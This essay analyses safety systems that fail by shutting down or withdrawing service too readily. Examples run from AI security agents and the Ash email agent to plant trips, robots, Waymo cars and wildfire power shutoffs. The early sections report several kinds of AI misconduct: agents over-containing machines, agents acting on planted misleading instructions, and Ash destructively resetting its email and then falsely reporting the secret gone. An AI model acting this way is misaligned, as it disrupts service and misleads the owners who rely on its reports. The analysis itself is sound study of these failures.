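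The problem did not show in the benchmark's reward. An agent gained 1 point for each correct containment and lost 0.5 for each wrong one, but the benchmark capped the total penalty for wrong actions. The two models that most often acted wrongly earned the highest rewards, and the most careful model, Sonnet 4.5, earned the lowest. Barnes acknowledges that an agent can score well by trying every available action, and warns against using total reward alone to decide whether an agent is ready for use.

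These agents had a safety objective and often had a better option, which was to look at more evidence first. GPT-5.2, for example, usually acted with more than ten steps left. It is less clear that withdrawing service improved the safety measure. Isolating a harmless machine does nothing to stop an attack, but an agent that isolates every suspicious machine is more likely to catch the infected one, much as a chat model that refuses every doubtful request will refuse more of the harmful ones. Excessive containment can therefore meet all three conditions when it is judged as a policy rather than by each action.

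The benchmark used simulated logs and had no real users to disrupt. The four models had not been trained on its reward, so their behaviour shows a readiness to act too soon but is weak evidence of what optimizing that reward would produce. In a preliminary experiment, Barnes trained a small model on the reward. It took a wrong containment action in 70% of incidents, which was no clear improvement on Sonnet 4.5.

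An attacker who can't take down a service directly might be able to exploit this readiness to act by tricking the defender into doing it. Barnes planted misleading instructions in the material the agents had to read. The most effective type, which imitated the language of security work, got the models to act on planted content 15–25% of the time.

Other tests have found agents doing too little. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks from ten compromised cloud machines and asked them for reports and a repair plan. The models reliably found problems that alerts had pointed to, but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. No model fully detected and resolved the problems on any machine. Because the agents worked from copies, the benchmark can't show whether the same models would also disrupt a live service more than necessary to contain an intrusion.

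### Ash and the email that stayed on the server

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that disabled a service to protect a secret. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing a small group of language-model agents for weaknesses. One agent, Ash, had its own email account. A researcher who was not Ash's owner gave it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email.

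Ash had no tool for deleting messages. As the researcher kept pressing, it looked for alternatives and presented a reset of its email setup as the "nuclear" option. She approved the reset, and Ash asked her to confirm before going ahead.

The reset erased the email setup on Ash's own machine, so Ash lost access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email in the account on the provider's website.

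Ash was pursuing a safety objective, keeping a secret, although the objective came from someone other than its principal. It also had better options than giving up email, such as asking the researcher to change her password, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, or consulting its owner first. But the case doesn't meet the second condition, because the shutdown didn't remove the message it was meant to remove. Only Ash's own report indicated success, so an owner who relied on it would have believed that losing email had achieved something.

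The incident is well documented because the conversation is public, but it is a single case from a study designed to find failures rather than to estimate how common they are. Ash acted only after a person had repeatedly asked for the deletion and twice approved the reset, so the case provides little evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

### The Kiro outage

A December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, attracted more attention but fits the definition less well. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the report, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system, which caused a 13-hour outage. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper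 relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Amazon disputes this account. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It also says no customers contacted it about the interruption. The newspaper had also reported a second outage. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon as calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

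The main disagreement is over blame, and both explanations could be partly right. Excessive permissions would have allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but they don't explain why deletion was chosen. The Decoder adds that the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as human operators, and that AWS made peer review of such changes mandatory only after the incidents.

Even if the newspaper's account is accurate, the outage doesn't meet the definition. One of the newspaper's sources said that the engineers let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". That describes a repair task, with no stated measure of harm for Kiro to minimize. Kiro deleted the environment as a step towards rebuilding it, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it gained anything from the system being offline. A smaller change might have been better, but that would make the deletion an ordinary,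 if damaging, mistake. AWS's internal report on the cause might show what Kiro's instructions were, but the company has not made it public.

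## Control systems that stop when unsure

A system can shut down too often even if it doesn't learn. Many controllers stop whenever they detect a fault or can't establish that it is safe to continue. This is often a good rule, but a designer who considers only the harm that a stop prevents will build a controller that stops too readily. Other designers also consider the harm that a stop causes, but only for one stop at a time, and overlook what happens when many stops occur at once.

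### False trips and sensor voting

Many industrial plants have a safety system, separate from the ordinary controls, that stops the process in an emergency. It might close a valve when the pressure in a pipeline gets too high. Engineers call it a dangerous failure if the valve stays open when the pressure is too high, and a false trip if it closes when the pressure is normal.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, classifies a fault that causes a false trip as a "safe failure". Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give reasons to doubt that label. Stopping and restarting a plant stresses its equipment, and accidents are more likely during start-up. Closing the wrong valve at the wrong moment can also create a hazard directly. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, adds that frequent false trips make operators lose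 trust in a safety function, so they may bypass it, sometimes permanently.

Designers can make dangerous failures rarer by adding sensors. In one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can trip the system alone. In two-out-of-three voting, at least two of three sensors must agree. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give standard approximations for the chance that a group of sensors fails when needed, and Ye gives the corresponding formulas for false trips:

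| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed | False trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λτ/2 | s |
| One out of two | ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2 | 2s |
| Two out of three | ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2 | 6(1 − β)²s²m + βs |

Here λ is the hourly rate at which a sensor develops a hidden dangerous fault, and τ is the number of hours between tests that would reveal it. The hourly rate of false alarms from one sensor is s, and m is the average time in hours to repair it. β is the share of faults with a common cause, such as a bad calibration, that disables all the sensors together. (The share can differ between dangerous faults and false alarms, but a single value keeps the example simple.)

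At time t after a test, the chance that a sensor has a hidden fault is about λt, which averages λτ/2 over the test interval τ. The chance that two independent sensors are both faulty is about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3. A two-out-of-three group fails if both sensors in any of its three pairs are faulty, so its chance of failure is three times as high. For a false trip in such a group, one of the three sensors must give a false alarm, at a rate of 3s, and one of the other two must do the same before the repair is finished, with a chance of about 2sm. The false-trip rate is the product, about 6s²m.

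Lundteigen and Rausand's sample values are one hidden fault per million hours, a test every 8,760 hours (once a year) and a common cause for 10% of faults. Suppose also that each sensor gives five false alarms per million hours and takes 24 hours to repair. For a plant with 100 such groups of sensors, the results are:

| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed | False trips per year in the plant |
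|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0044 (1 in 228) | 4.4 |
| One out of two | 0.00046 (1 in 2,180) | 8.8 |
| Two out of three | 0.00050 (1 in 2,000) | 0.44 |

Adding a second sensor that can trip the system alone makes a dangerous failure almost ten times less likely but doubles the number of false trips. A textbook formula that Lundteigen and Rausand quote gives 1.9 times as many, because when one cause sets off false alarms in both sensors, the system trips only once. Two-out-of-three voting, in which at least two of three sensors must agree to trip the system, is nearly as safe as the two-sensor arrangement and produces about a twentieth as many false trips.

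Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) describes one-out-of-two voting as the "safe" arrangement, and it has the lowest chance of failure in the table. A designer who looked only at that column would choose it and might then add a third sensor that could also trip the system alone. It would reduce the chance of failure by less than 5%, because common causes already account for nearly all of it, but would increase false trips by half. IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, guards against this by requiring designers to specify a maximum rate of false trips. Ye reports that safety engineers often ignore the requirement, partly because the standard gives no formula for the rate.

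Repairs raise the same problem. In another of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, two sensors protect a plant, and a faulty one takes a month to repair. If the plant keeps running with both sensors disconnected, the repair period adds 0.00146 to the safety system's chance of failing when needed, 57 times as much as independent hidden faults do. Keeping the working sensor connected removes most of this added risk, and stopping the plant removes all of it, because a stopped plant doesn't need the safety system. By this measure, stopping is always the best option, as it was for the three-mode server.

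### The freezing robot

A mobile robot crossing a crowded room has to predict where people will walk. Planning programs have usually predicted each person's path separately and then looked for a route that avoids all of them. When the room is crowded enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

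*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that predicting people's paths more accurately can't solve the freezing problem, because a robot would freeze in a dense enough crowd even if it knew everyone's future path exactly. Many researchers had tried to improve these predictions because a planner's uncertainty about where a person will be grows with every second it looks ahead, and people's possible positions soon cover the whole floor.

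He gives each possible route a total penalty based on its length and any collisions. If people's paths are fixed, each additional person takes up space the robot could have used. The penalty for the best remaining route therefore rises as the crowd grows, and uncertainty about the paths raises it further. For example, a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder leaves no gap, so a robot that treats their paths as fixed has to go all the way around them.

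But people's paths are not fixed. Pedestrians who see someone coming move aside a little and expect the other person to do the same. Trautman and Krause's solution is to predict the paths of the robot and the people jointly. In the version in Trautman's thesis, the probability of a set of paths is

p(r, f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ ψ(r, f₁, …, fₙ) · p(r) · p(f₁) ⋯ p(fₙ)

Here r is the robot's path, f₁ to fₙ are the paths of n people, and each p on the right is a separate prediction. The new term ψ makes near-collisions unlikely. For each pair of walkers at each moment, it includes a factor of 1 − α·exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between them and w sets how much room they need. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, about 0.4 if they are w apart, and close to 1 if they are far apart. The most probable sets of paths are then those in which everyone adjusts slightly. The robot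 takes the first step of its path in the most probable set, then observes the crowd again and repeats the calculation.

This model expects pedestrians to cooperate, but if one keeps walking straight ahead, the new observations outweigh that expectation and the robot goes around. Trautman rejects the assumption that people will always get out of the way because it would produce an "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous robot.

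In an early test, Trautman used video of crowds at the door of a university building in Zurich. For each of ten crossings, he gave two planners the start and destination of a real pedestrian. The planner with separate predictions took the longest paths, averaging 403 pixels on the video image, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 370 for the cooperative planner. Despite its detours, it twice came within 13 pixels of someone, closer than Trautman counted as safe, while the cooperative planner did so once. The people in the video could not react to either planner and had already made room for the real pedestrian, so the test shows only that the cooperative planner anticipated that gap.

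Trautman then ran a real robot 488 times through a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. Trautman and Patel reproduce the results in their slides, *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*. With separate predictions, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe, compared with 19% of 108 runs with the most advanced cooperative planner. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners consistently failed. In one run without cooperation, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

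The same experiment included a simpler planner that drove the robot straight ahead and rejected any speed that made the risk of collision too high. According to the slides, it was always safe, so it would have had a perfect record if measured only by collisions, but Trautman found it inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

Besides cooperation, another remedy is to add a planner that directs the robot towards less crowded parts of the room, as *Finding the Easy Way Through* (2025) does. In simulations, this let the robot reach its goal faster without compromising safety. The planner helps only if a less crowded route exists.

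### Safety filters that halt short of the goal

A robot can also get stuck when it is alone. Many robots have one controller that drives towards the goal and a second that overrides it whenever necessary to prevent a collision. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this arrangement, called a safety filter.

The filter usually relies on a control barrier function h(x), a number that is positive when the robot's state x is safe and zero at the edge of the unsafe region. Let u be the robot's command, such as a velocity, and let u₀ be the command that the first controller proposes. At each moment the filter solves

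minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −a·h(x)

where a is a positive constant. In words, the filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that doesn't let h fall too fast. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe, provided that it can always carry out a command that meets the condition.

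Suppose a robot's goal is at the origin of a map, with distances in metres, and a long wall stands in the way with its near face at x = 4. Near the middle of the wall, h is the robot's distance from that face, x − 4. The first controller always drives straight at the goal, at a speed in metres per second equal to the remaining distance in metres. When the robot is at (6, 1), the controller proposes a velocity of (−6, −1). With a = 1, the filter limits the speed towards the wall to 2, so it changes the command to (−2, −1). At the wall, the filter leaves only the sideways movement, which carries the robot to (4, 0). The controller then proposes (−4, 0), which the filter reduces to zero. The robot stays there permanently, 4 metres short of its goal, although it could have driven around the end of the wall.

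Control engineers call such a point an undesired equilibrium. Neither controller is faulty. The first doesn't take the wall into account, and the filter compares commands only for the present moment, when any sideways movement would be further from the proposed command than standing still. Increasing a would let the robot approach the wall faster, but it would still stop in the same place. If the obstacle were a round pillar instead of a long wall, a small sideways push would free the robot, because it could slide around the curved surface.

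Some designs combine safety and progress in a single calculation. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) identifies all the points where such a system could come to rest. It shows how to choose a parameter so that the unwanted points disappear or lie close to the goal, then proposes a modified calculation. The 2025 stability analysis describes another remedy, in which a neural network predicts how long the robot will be stuck and the system adjusts the filter to reduce that time. This approach measures the loss of service directly, which the ordinary filter does not do.

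Besides stopping at a resting point, a system can stay safe without making progress by repeating the same movement forever. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also analyses these repeating movements, called limit cycles. For linear systems, which have relatively simple mathematics, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) derives conditions under which a filtered system gets stuck, drifts away without limit or reaches its goal from every starting point. A designer can check such conditions before building the system. A proof that the filter prevents collisions does not show that the robot will reach its goal, so the designer has to establish that separately.

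### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power outage

When a driverless car can't or shouldn't continue its trip, it is supposed to make a minimal-risk stop, a stable halt where a crash is unlikely. Ideally the car parks at the side of the road. If it can't get there, it may stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing, which is less safe because other drivers have to avoid it.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo's driverless cars during the outage. Some stopped abruptly and did not cross intersections with dark lights, while others stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, also reported cars freezing mid-ride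 across the city.

Waymo's account supports these reports, though in milder language. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog led to delays that added to congestion. Waymo attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

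The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often get through intersections with dark traffic lights. Waymo's account doesn't include how many cars stopped or how long they waited, so nobody outside the company can tell how often they stalled or how much of the gridlock they caused.

A confirmation check is a sensible precaution for one car. If the answer comes within seconds, the car loses almost nothing and avoids a possible crash. But a power outage leads many cars to request help at once, so it is a common cause, like a bad calibration that disables several sensors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a support centre can answer ten requests a minute and normally receives five. If an outage raises this to 30, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait half an hour.

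The stopped cars can also block each other, as Stanford CIS noted of some of the robotaxis in the images. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. The planners that froze in crowds had a similar flaw because they predicted each pedestrian's movement separately.

### When a stop stops being safe

The trade-off is the same as for a reactor trip on a possible false alarm, except that the cost of stopping a car grows with every minute it waits. Let p be the chance that continuing without confirmation causes an accident, H the harm from that accident, c the cost of each minute that the vehicle stands still, and T the number of minutes until it can move again. Waiting is better as long as

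p · H > c · T

Suppose an accident would do 100,000 units of harm and crossing without confirmation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. The expected harm from crossing is then 10 units. If a stopped car does 1 unit of harm a minute through delays, waiting is better for up to ten minutes. If the car is blocking an ambulance and the harm rises to 10 units a minute, the limit falls to one minute. The wait in the invented example lasts half an hour, so stopping is the wrong choice in both cases.

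This can happen even when the chance of an accident is the same as on any other night with a dark traffic light, because other vehicles elsewhere raise T and c. A car that judges only the risk in front of it would miss this, so the company has to supply the information. After the outage, Waymo said it was giving its cars more information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but it may also let cars cross when a person would have told them to wait. Waymo's account gives no data on that risk.

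The stalls were probably failures of the fleet's design, by the definition used earlier, even where an individual car was right to wait. Stopping reduced the chance of a crash, but there were better options, such as pulling over when help was slow to arrive. Later that day, when Waymo suspended service to avoid blocking emergency vehicles, it told its cars to pull over and park. Waymo didn't explain in its account whether the cars already waiting in intersections could have done this sooner.

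Defenders of stopping can reasonably reply that a halt is the right default where restarting is easy. A metal press can restart at the push of a button, while a mistake could sever someone's hand, so even a high rate of false stops may be acceptable. Waymo makes a similar point when it says that its confirmation checks worked well in smaller outages. But the argument depends on how much disruption all the stops cause together. In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues (2023) note that factory robots often have to stop whenever a person enters a fixed zone around them, which can lead to excessive downtime. They propose a way to guarantee that robot and person don't collide while keeping the robot running as much as possible.

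A fail-safe design responds to a fault by going to a safe state, usually a stop. Where restarting is expensive or stopping is itself dangerous, engineers need a fail-operational design, which keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance, at least until it can reach a safe state. An aircraft's flight controls, for example, have to be fail-operational. A driverless car can use both approaches by keeping enough steering, braking and computing power after a fault to leave the traffic lane, then coming to a full stop.

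Two-out-of-three voting is a small example of fail-operational design. If one sensor misses a real emergency, the other two can still trip the system, and if one gives a false alarm, the plant keeps running. A one-out-of-two group can also handle a missed emergency, but a single false alarm shuts the plant down. Tolerating both faults requires a third sensor, and larger systems can cost much more to protect because they may need duplicates of whole computers or power supplies. Continuing to run after a fault also adds a risk that a prompt stop would avoid, since the remaining parts may be faulty too.

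In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at major events after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several of the cars could not get through flooded streets during a November storm and caused traffic jams. Waymo suspended service only after the cars were stuck. A few days later, it agreed to suspend service before the next storm, according to St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). Passengers lose their rides in both cases, but a planned pause, like a planned power cut before dangerous winds, gives the operator time to choose where and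 how the system stops.

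## Operations research: the grid that is switched off and the queue that admits no one

Power companies in dry regions sometimes switch off lines before a windstorm, because a line without current can't start a fire. A planner told only to minimize wildfire risk would therefore black out the whole network. Researchers have studied such choices for decades in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics used to run power grids, factories and queues. Their models usually include an explicit term for service, so a researcher can vary its weight and see at what point customers start to lose service.

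### Choosing which lines to switch off

Rhodes, Ntaimo and Roald (2020), in *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs*, propose a model for planning a shutoff. The network consists of generators, lines and buses, which are the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Each has a variable equal to 1 if it stays on and 0 if the operator switches it off. The demand for electricity at a bus is called a load, and a variable between 0 and 1 gives the share of it that still receives power. A solver then looks for the combination of values that will

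maximize (1 − α)·D − α·R

Here D is the total load served, with optional extra weight for places such as hospitals. R is the wildfire risk, summed over everything that stays on. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much wildfire risk matters compared with service.

The risk values come from a map, which in the paper's test case rates low-risk areas 0, medium 1, high 2 and extreme 4. Each 10 kilometres of line adds the value of the area it crosses, and the value doubles for lower-voltage lines because wind is more likely to blow branches into them. A lower-voltage line that runs for 30 kilometres through an extreme area therefore has a risk of 3 × 4 × 2 = 24.

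In the solver's plan, power must also balance at every bus, no line may carry more than its capacity, and a line that is off carries nothing. If power can reach customers by another route, the solver can switch off a dangerous line without disconnecting anyone.

Rhodes and colleagues tried the model on a simulated network of 73 buses in the south-western United States, with an artificial risk map. They compared it with two simpler rules. One switches off every line whose risk exceeds a threshold, and the other switches off a whole region.

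| Plan | Wildfire risk | Load served (MW) | Load lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 746.2 | 8,550 | 0 |
| Model, α = 0.01 | 319.5 | 8,540 | 10 |
| Line threshold, moderate | 332.8 | 8,220 | 330 |
| Model, α = 0.15 | 58.4 | 7,210 | 1,340 |
| Line threshold, strict | 70.8 | 6,260 | 2,290 |
| Whole region off | 186.1 | 5,700 | 2,850 |

With α = 0.01, the model removes 57% of the risk and about 0.1% of the service. Raising α to 0.15 removes most of the remaining risk but cuts another 1,330 megawatts of service. The threshold rules do worse because they don't account for how much power a line carries. They may switch off a risky line that many customers need while leaving on a less risky one that nobody needs. Switching off the whole region leaves three times as much risk as the model's stricter plan and provides 1,510 megawatts less service.

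As α rises further, the load served falls slowly, then drops to zero when α reaches 1 and the model "turns everything off". Part of that final drop does not improve safety, because much of the test network lies in areas with a risk of 0 and could stay on without increasing R. But at α = 1 the objective gives no weight to load served, so keeping even harmless equipment on does not improve the result.

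Rhodes and colleagues solved the problem for values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and left the choice of α to the operator, because the map's risk values are only relative and the cost of a blackout is hard to estimate.

D also omits some losses of service. The optimized network has little redundancy, so one further fault could disconnect many more customers. Some plans split the grid into separate islands, which may not run stably in practice. The model also covers only a single moment, so it leaves out the time crews spend inspecting lines before switching them back on, which lengthens an outage.

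### California's shutoffs in autumn 2019

California's utilities had good reason to fear fires. The 2018 Camp Fire, which started at a power line, killed 84 people and did an estimated $9.3 billion of damage to homes, according to Rhodes and colleagues. The utility responsible, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), filed for bankruptcy after this and other fires.

In October 2019, PG&E cut power to 735,440 customer accounts from the 9th to the 12th and to 967,700 from the 26th to the 29th. An account is usually a household or business. Across October and November, California's three largest private utilities cut off about 2.15 million accounts, counting an account again each time it lost power. Nearly 77,000 of these depended on electricity for medical needs.

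These figures come from *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (DeAngelis, 2021), which the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted in June 2021. The CPUC concluded that the utilities concentrated on harm from wildfire, which "was only part of the necessary analysis". It found that they largely failed to identify the dangers of an outage to schoolchildren, businesses and people who rely on medical equipment, or to weigh those dangers against the risk of fire. The CPUC had required such an assessment since 2012.

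The utilities' revenues gave them little reason to make one. PG&E estimated that shutoffs in 2019 cost it $13.8 million in sales, at most about $7 for each account it cut off that autumn. Utilities could also recover lost sales by charging customers more later. The decision ended that recovery for future shutoffs, so a utility now loses more revenue the more customers it disconnects and the longer they go without power. The rule applies until the utility shows that it has improved at weighing public harm. DeAngelis chose the rule over a fine for the 2019 events in order to create a continuing incentive.

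The charge is small compared with the damage from a major fire, and it is based on the price of the unsold electricity, which may be far below what the electricity was worth to a patient at home. The decision's other requirement, that utilities now quantify the harm from each outage and explain how they weighed it, may therefore matter more. In a separate case, the CPUC (2021) penalized PG&E $106 million for breaking the commission's guidelines during the same shutoffs, although $86 million in credits that customers had already received reduced this to $20 million. CBS News reported that, among other failures, PG&E had given about 50,000 customers no advance notice.

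WSVN's *California opens investigation into companies shutting off power during wildfires* reports that PG&E defended the late-October shutoff as "the correct decision" given the weather, but conceded that shutoffs on this scale were unsustainable. Evidence from the first large shutoff supports PG&E's defense. The company found at least 100 cases of wind damage along the lines it had switched off, and any of them could have started a fire.

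The 2019 shutoffs clearly meet the first two conditions for a shutdown-as-solution failure, because the utilities were pursuing a safety objective and reduced the risk by withdrawing service. It is less certain whether a better option was available. DeAngelis concludes only that proper weighing might have led to fewer or more targeted shutoffs. Results from the 73-bus network also suggest that a narrower shutoff can be safer than a broad one, but that network and its risk map were artificial.

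### Shutoff models since 2025

Utilities commonly still switch off each line whose risk passes a threshold, according to Huang, Dilkina and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk*. One obstacle to replacing this rule is that the full problem can take more than 24 hours to solve on a large, realistic network, which is too long for a plan that depends on the day's weather. Huang and colleagues train a program on earlier solutions to predict which lines to switch off, and a solver then refines the prediction. Their model minimizes the load lost while keeping the total risk of the energized lines below a limit, so an optimal plan cuts off no more load than the limit requires.

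Other recent models plan for a whole fire event. *Sequential Operational Decision-Making for Power System Resilience Under Evolving Wildfires* (2026) uses the same kinds of on/off variables and weighted load as Rhodes and colleagues, but lets the risk change from one stage to the next. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Enhancing Power System Resilience during Wildfires* (Zhao, Raut and colleagues, 2026) penalizes unserved load much more than energy purchases, so that the model keeps the power on wherever it is safe.

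A reinforcement-learning agent can also learn when to cut off customers' power. In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Raut, Zhao and Moreira (2026) trained an agent whose reward subtracts the costs of energy, switching and lost load. In their simulator, a line in the fire zone becomes much more likely to fail once its power flow passes a threshold. They compared the agent with a fixed plan that assumed the risk rises steadily with power flow.

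In the first test, the fixed plan and the agent differed most when the threshold was 40% to 60% of a line's capacity. The fixed plan overestimated the risk of moderate flows, so it spent $600 on switching, while the agent spent $400. The plan's total cost was $1,842 to $1,912, compared with about $1,700 for the agent. Overestimating danger can therefore cause needless intervention even when the objective includes service.

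The second test simulated an extreme fire in which a line carrying more than 10% of its capacity had up to a 90% chance of failing. The agent deliberately cut off four loads so that almost no power had to cross the fire zone. It averaged 0.20 line failures per episode, compared with 1.14 for the fixed plan, and its total cost was 17% lower. Under the agent's reward, this partial shutdown was the right choice because it prevented larger losses of service later.

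That standard is incomplete, however, because the reward has no term for the damage a fire does to people or homes. A failed line matters only because it can't deliver power. In the second test, the price of lost load was ten times the price of energy, but in the first, both were $10 per megawatt-hour, so leaving a customer without power cost about as much as buying the power to supply them. Only a further charge for reactive power, which the grid needs to maintain its voltage, favoured serving the customer. The agent still found layouts that shed no load for some thresholds, but such a low price on lost load gives customers little protection.

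### The queue with a closed door

A manager who has to keep waiting times short can do so by turning customers away. Suppose customers arrive at random at an average rate of λ = 0.9 a minute, and a single server completes an average of μ = 1 a minute while busy. With the usual assumptions about randomness, the average time a customer spends in the system, including both waiting and service, is

W = 1/(μ − λ) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 minutes

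If the manager admits only a share q of arrivals, chosen at random, the arrival rate falls to 0.9q and the average time to 1/(1 − 0.9q). To keep the average to 2 minutes, 0.9q can be at most 0.5, so the manager can admit at most about 56% of arrivals. As q approaches zero, the average approaches 1 minute, which is the average service time. The people turned away don't count towards the average, so it keeps improving as the manager turns more of them away.

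A manager who can see the queue has a better option, which is to refuse people only when it is long:

| Rule | Share of arrivals admitted | Average minutes in system |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 100% | 10 |
| Refuse 10% at random | 90% | 5.3 |
| Refuse 44% at random | 56% | 2 |
| Refuse 90% at random | 10% | 1.1 |
| Admit if fewer than three are in the system | 79% | 1.9 |
| Admit only if the server is free | 53% | 1 |

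Refusing people at random turns some away even when the server is idle. With 56% admitted at random, the server is idle half the time. Under the rule that allows up to three people in the system, it is idle only 29% of the time, and the average is still below 2 minutes.

The last row shows that the manager can reach the minimum of 1 minute and still serve more than half of the people who arrive, by admitting them only when the server is free. But a manager told only to minimize average time has no reason to prefer this rule to one that admits a single customer a day.

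Lazar (1983), in *The throughput time delay function of an M/M/1 queue*, studied the problem for computer networks, where the customers are packets of data. He showed that a "window" maximizes throughput, the number of packets served per unit of time, when the average delay must stay below a limit. The sender transmits at full speed whenever the system holds fewer than a set number of packets, and otherwise stops. The size of the window follows easily from the delay limit, as Lazar (1981) noted in *Optimal control of queueing networks*. A stricter limit gives a smaller window, but the sender still transmits whenever there is room.

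In the example, a window of three gives an average of 1.93 minutes and a window of four gives 2.37, so three is the largest that meets the 2-minute limit. The manager can use the small remaining allowance by also admitting a fourth person about 13% of the time, which raises the share admitted to almost 80%. *Optimality Results for a Simple Flow Control Problem* (1987) similarly finds that the best policy is a threshold that uses the whole allowance, in this case for a queue that operates in discrete time steps and has a limit on its average length. The paper treats the queue as a constrained Markov decision process, which a later section covers.

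Tolls are another way to regulate a queue. According to *Distributionally Robust Observable Strategic Queues* (2022), Naor was the first to study them. In his 1969 model, arriving customers see the length of the queue and decide whether to join. They consider their own wait but not the delay they cause for later arrivals, so too many join.

Suppose each service is worth 6.5 units to a customer and each minute in the system costs 1 unit. A customer who finds five people ahead expects to spend 6 minutes there and still gains 0.5, so people join until there are six in the system. Together, they gain about 2.7 units a minute. If they stopped joining once there were three in the system, they would gain about 3.2, the most any such limit can achieve. A toll of 3 units produces this result, because someone who finds three people ahead would now lose 0.5 by joining.

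The toll can also be too high. Above 5.5 units, nobody joins even when the server is free, so the gain from service falls to zero. Naor's calculation avoids this outcome because it includes the value of each service as well as the cost of waiting. *Learning-based Optimal Admission Control in a Single Server Queuing System* (2022) describes the same problem for a dispatcher who admits or refuses customers directly, and the best policy is again a fixed threshold.

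### Disconnecting customers to save the grid

After a short circuit, the voltage on a power grid can stay too low even after the fault has cleared. Operators may then shed load, meaning they disconnect some customers to help the voltage recover. Automatic relays usually do this when the local voltage falls below a threshold, but they don't coordinate with each other and can disconnect more customers than necessary.

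Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, trained an agent to do the job instead. At each step, its reward is

r = c₁·ΣΔV − c₂·ΣΔP − c₃·u

unless some voltage is still below 95% of its normal level more than four seconds after the fault clears. In that case, the reward for the step is −1,000.

The first term measures how far each voltage falls short of a recovery standard, which requires 80% of the normal level within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. ΔV is zero if the voltage meets the standard and negative if it doesn't, so a larger c₁ encourages the agent to shed load early. ΔP is the amount of load the agent disconnects at a bus during the step, and c₂ sets the penalty for it. The last term uses u to penalize attempts to disconnect customers at a bus that has none left.

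If c₂ were zero, the agent could disconnect every customer under its control without penalty, and would have no reason to stop once the voltage had recovered. If c₂ were very large, it would tolerate low voltage to avoid disconnecting anyone. Vu and colleagues don't give values for the weights, so readers can't tell how the agent weighs one harm against the other. If c₂ were 100, for example, disconnecting another 0.1 units of load would reduce the reward by 10 points. The agent should then disconnect that load whenever doing so lowers the chance of a single step with a −1,000 penalty by more than one percentage point.

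The penalty also depends only on how much load the agent disconnects, not on how long customers stay without power. This makes little difference in a simulation that lasts a few seconds, but it could matter a great deal if crews took hours to reconnect them.

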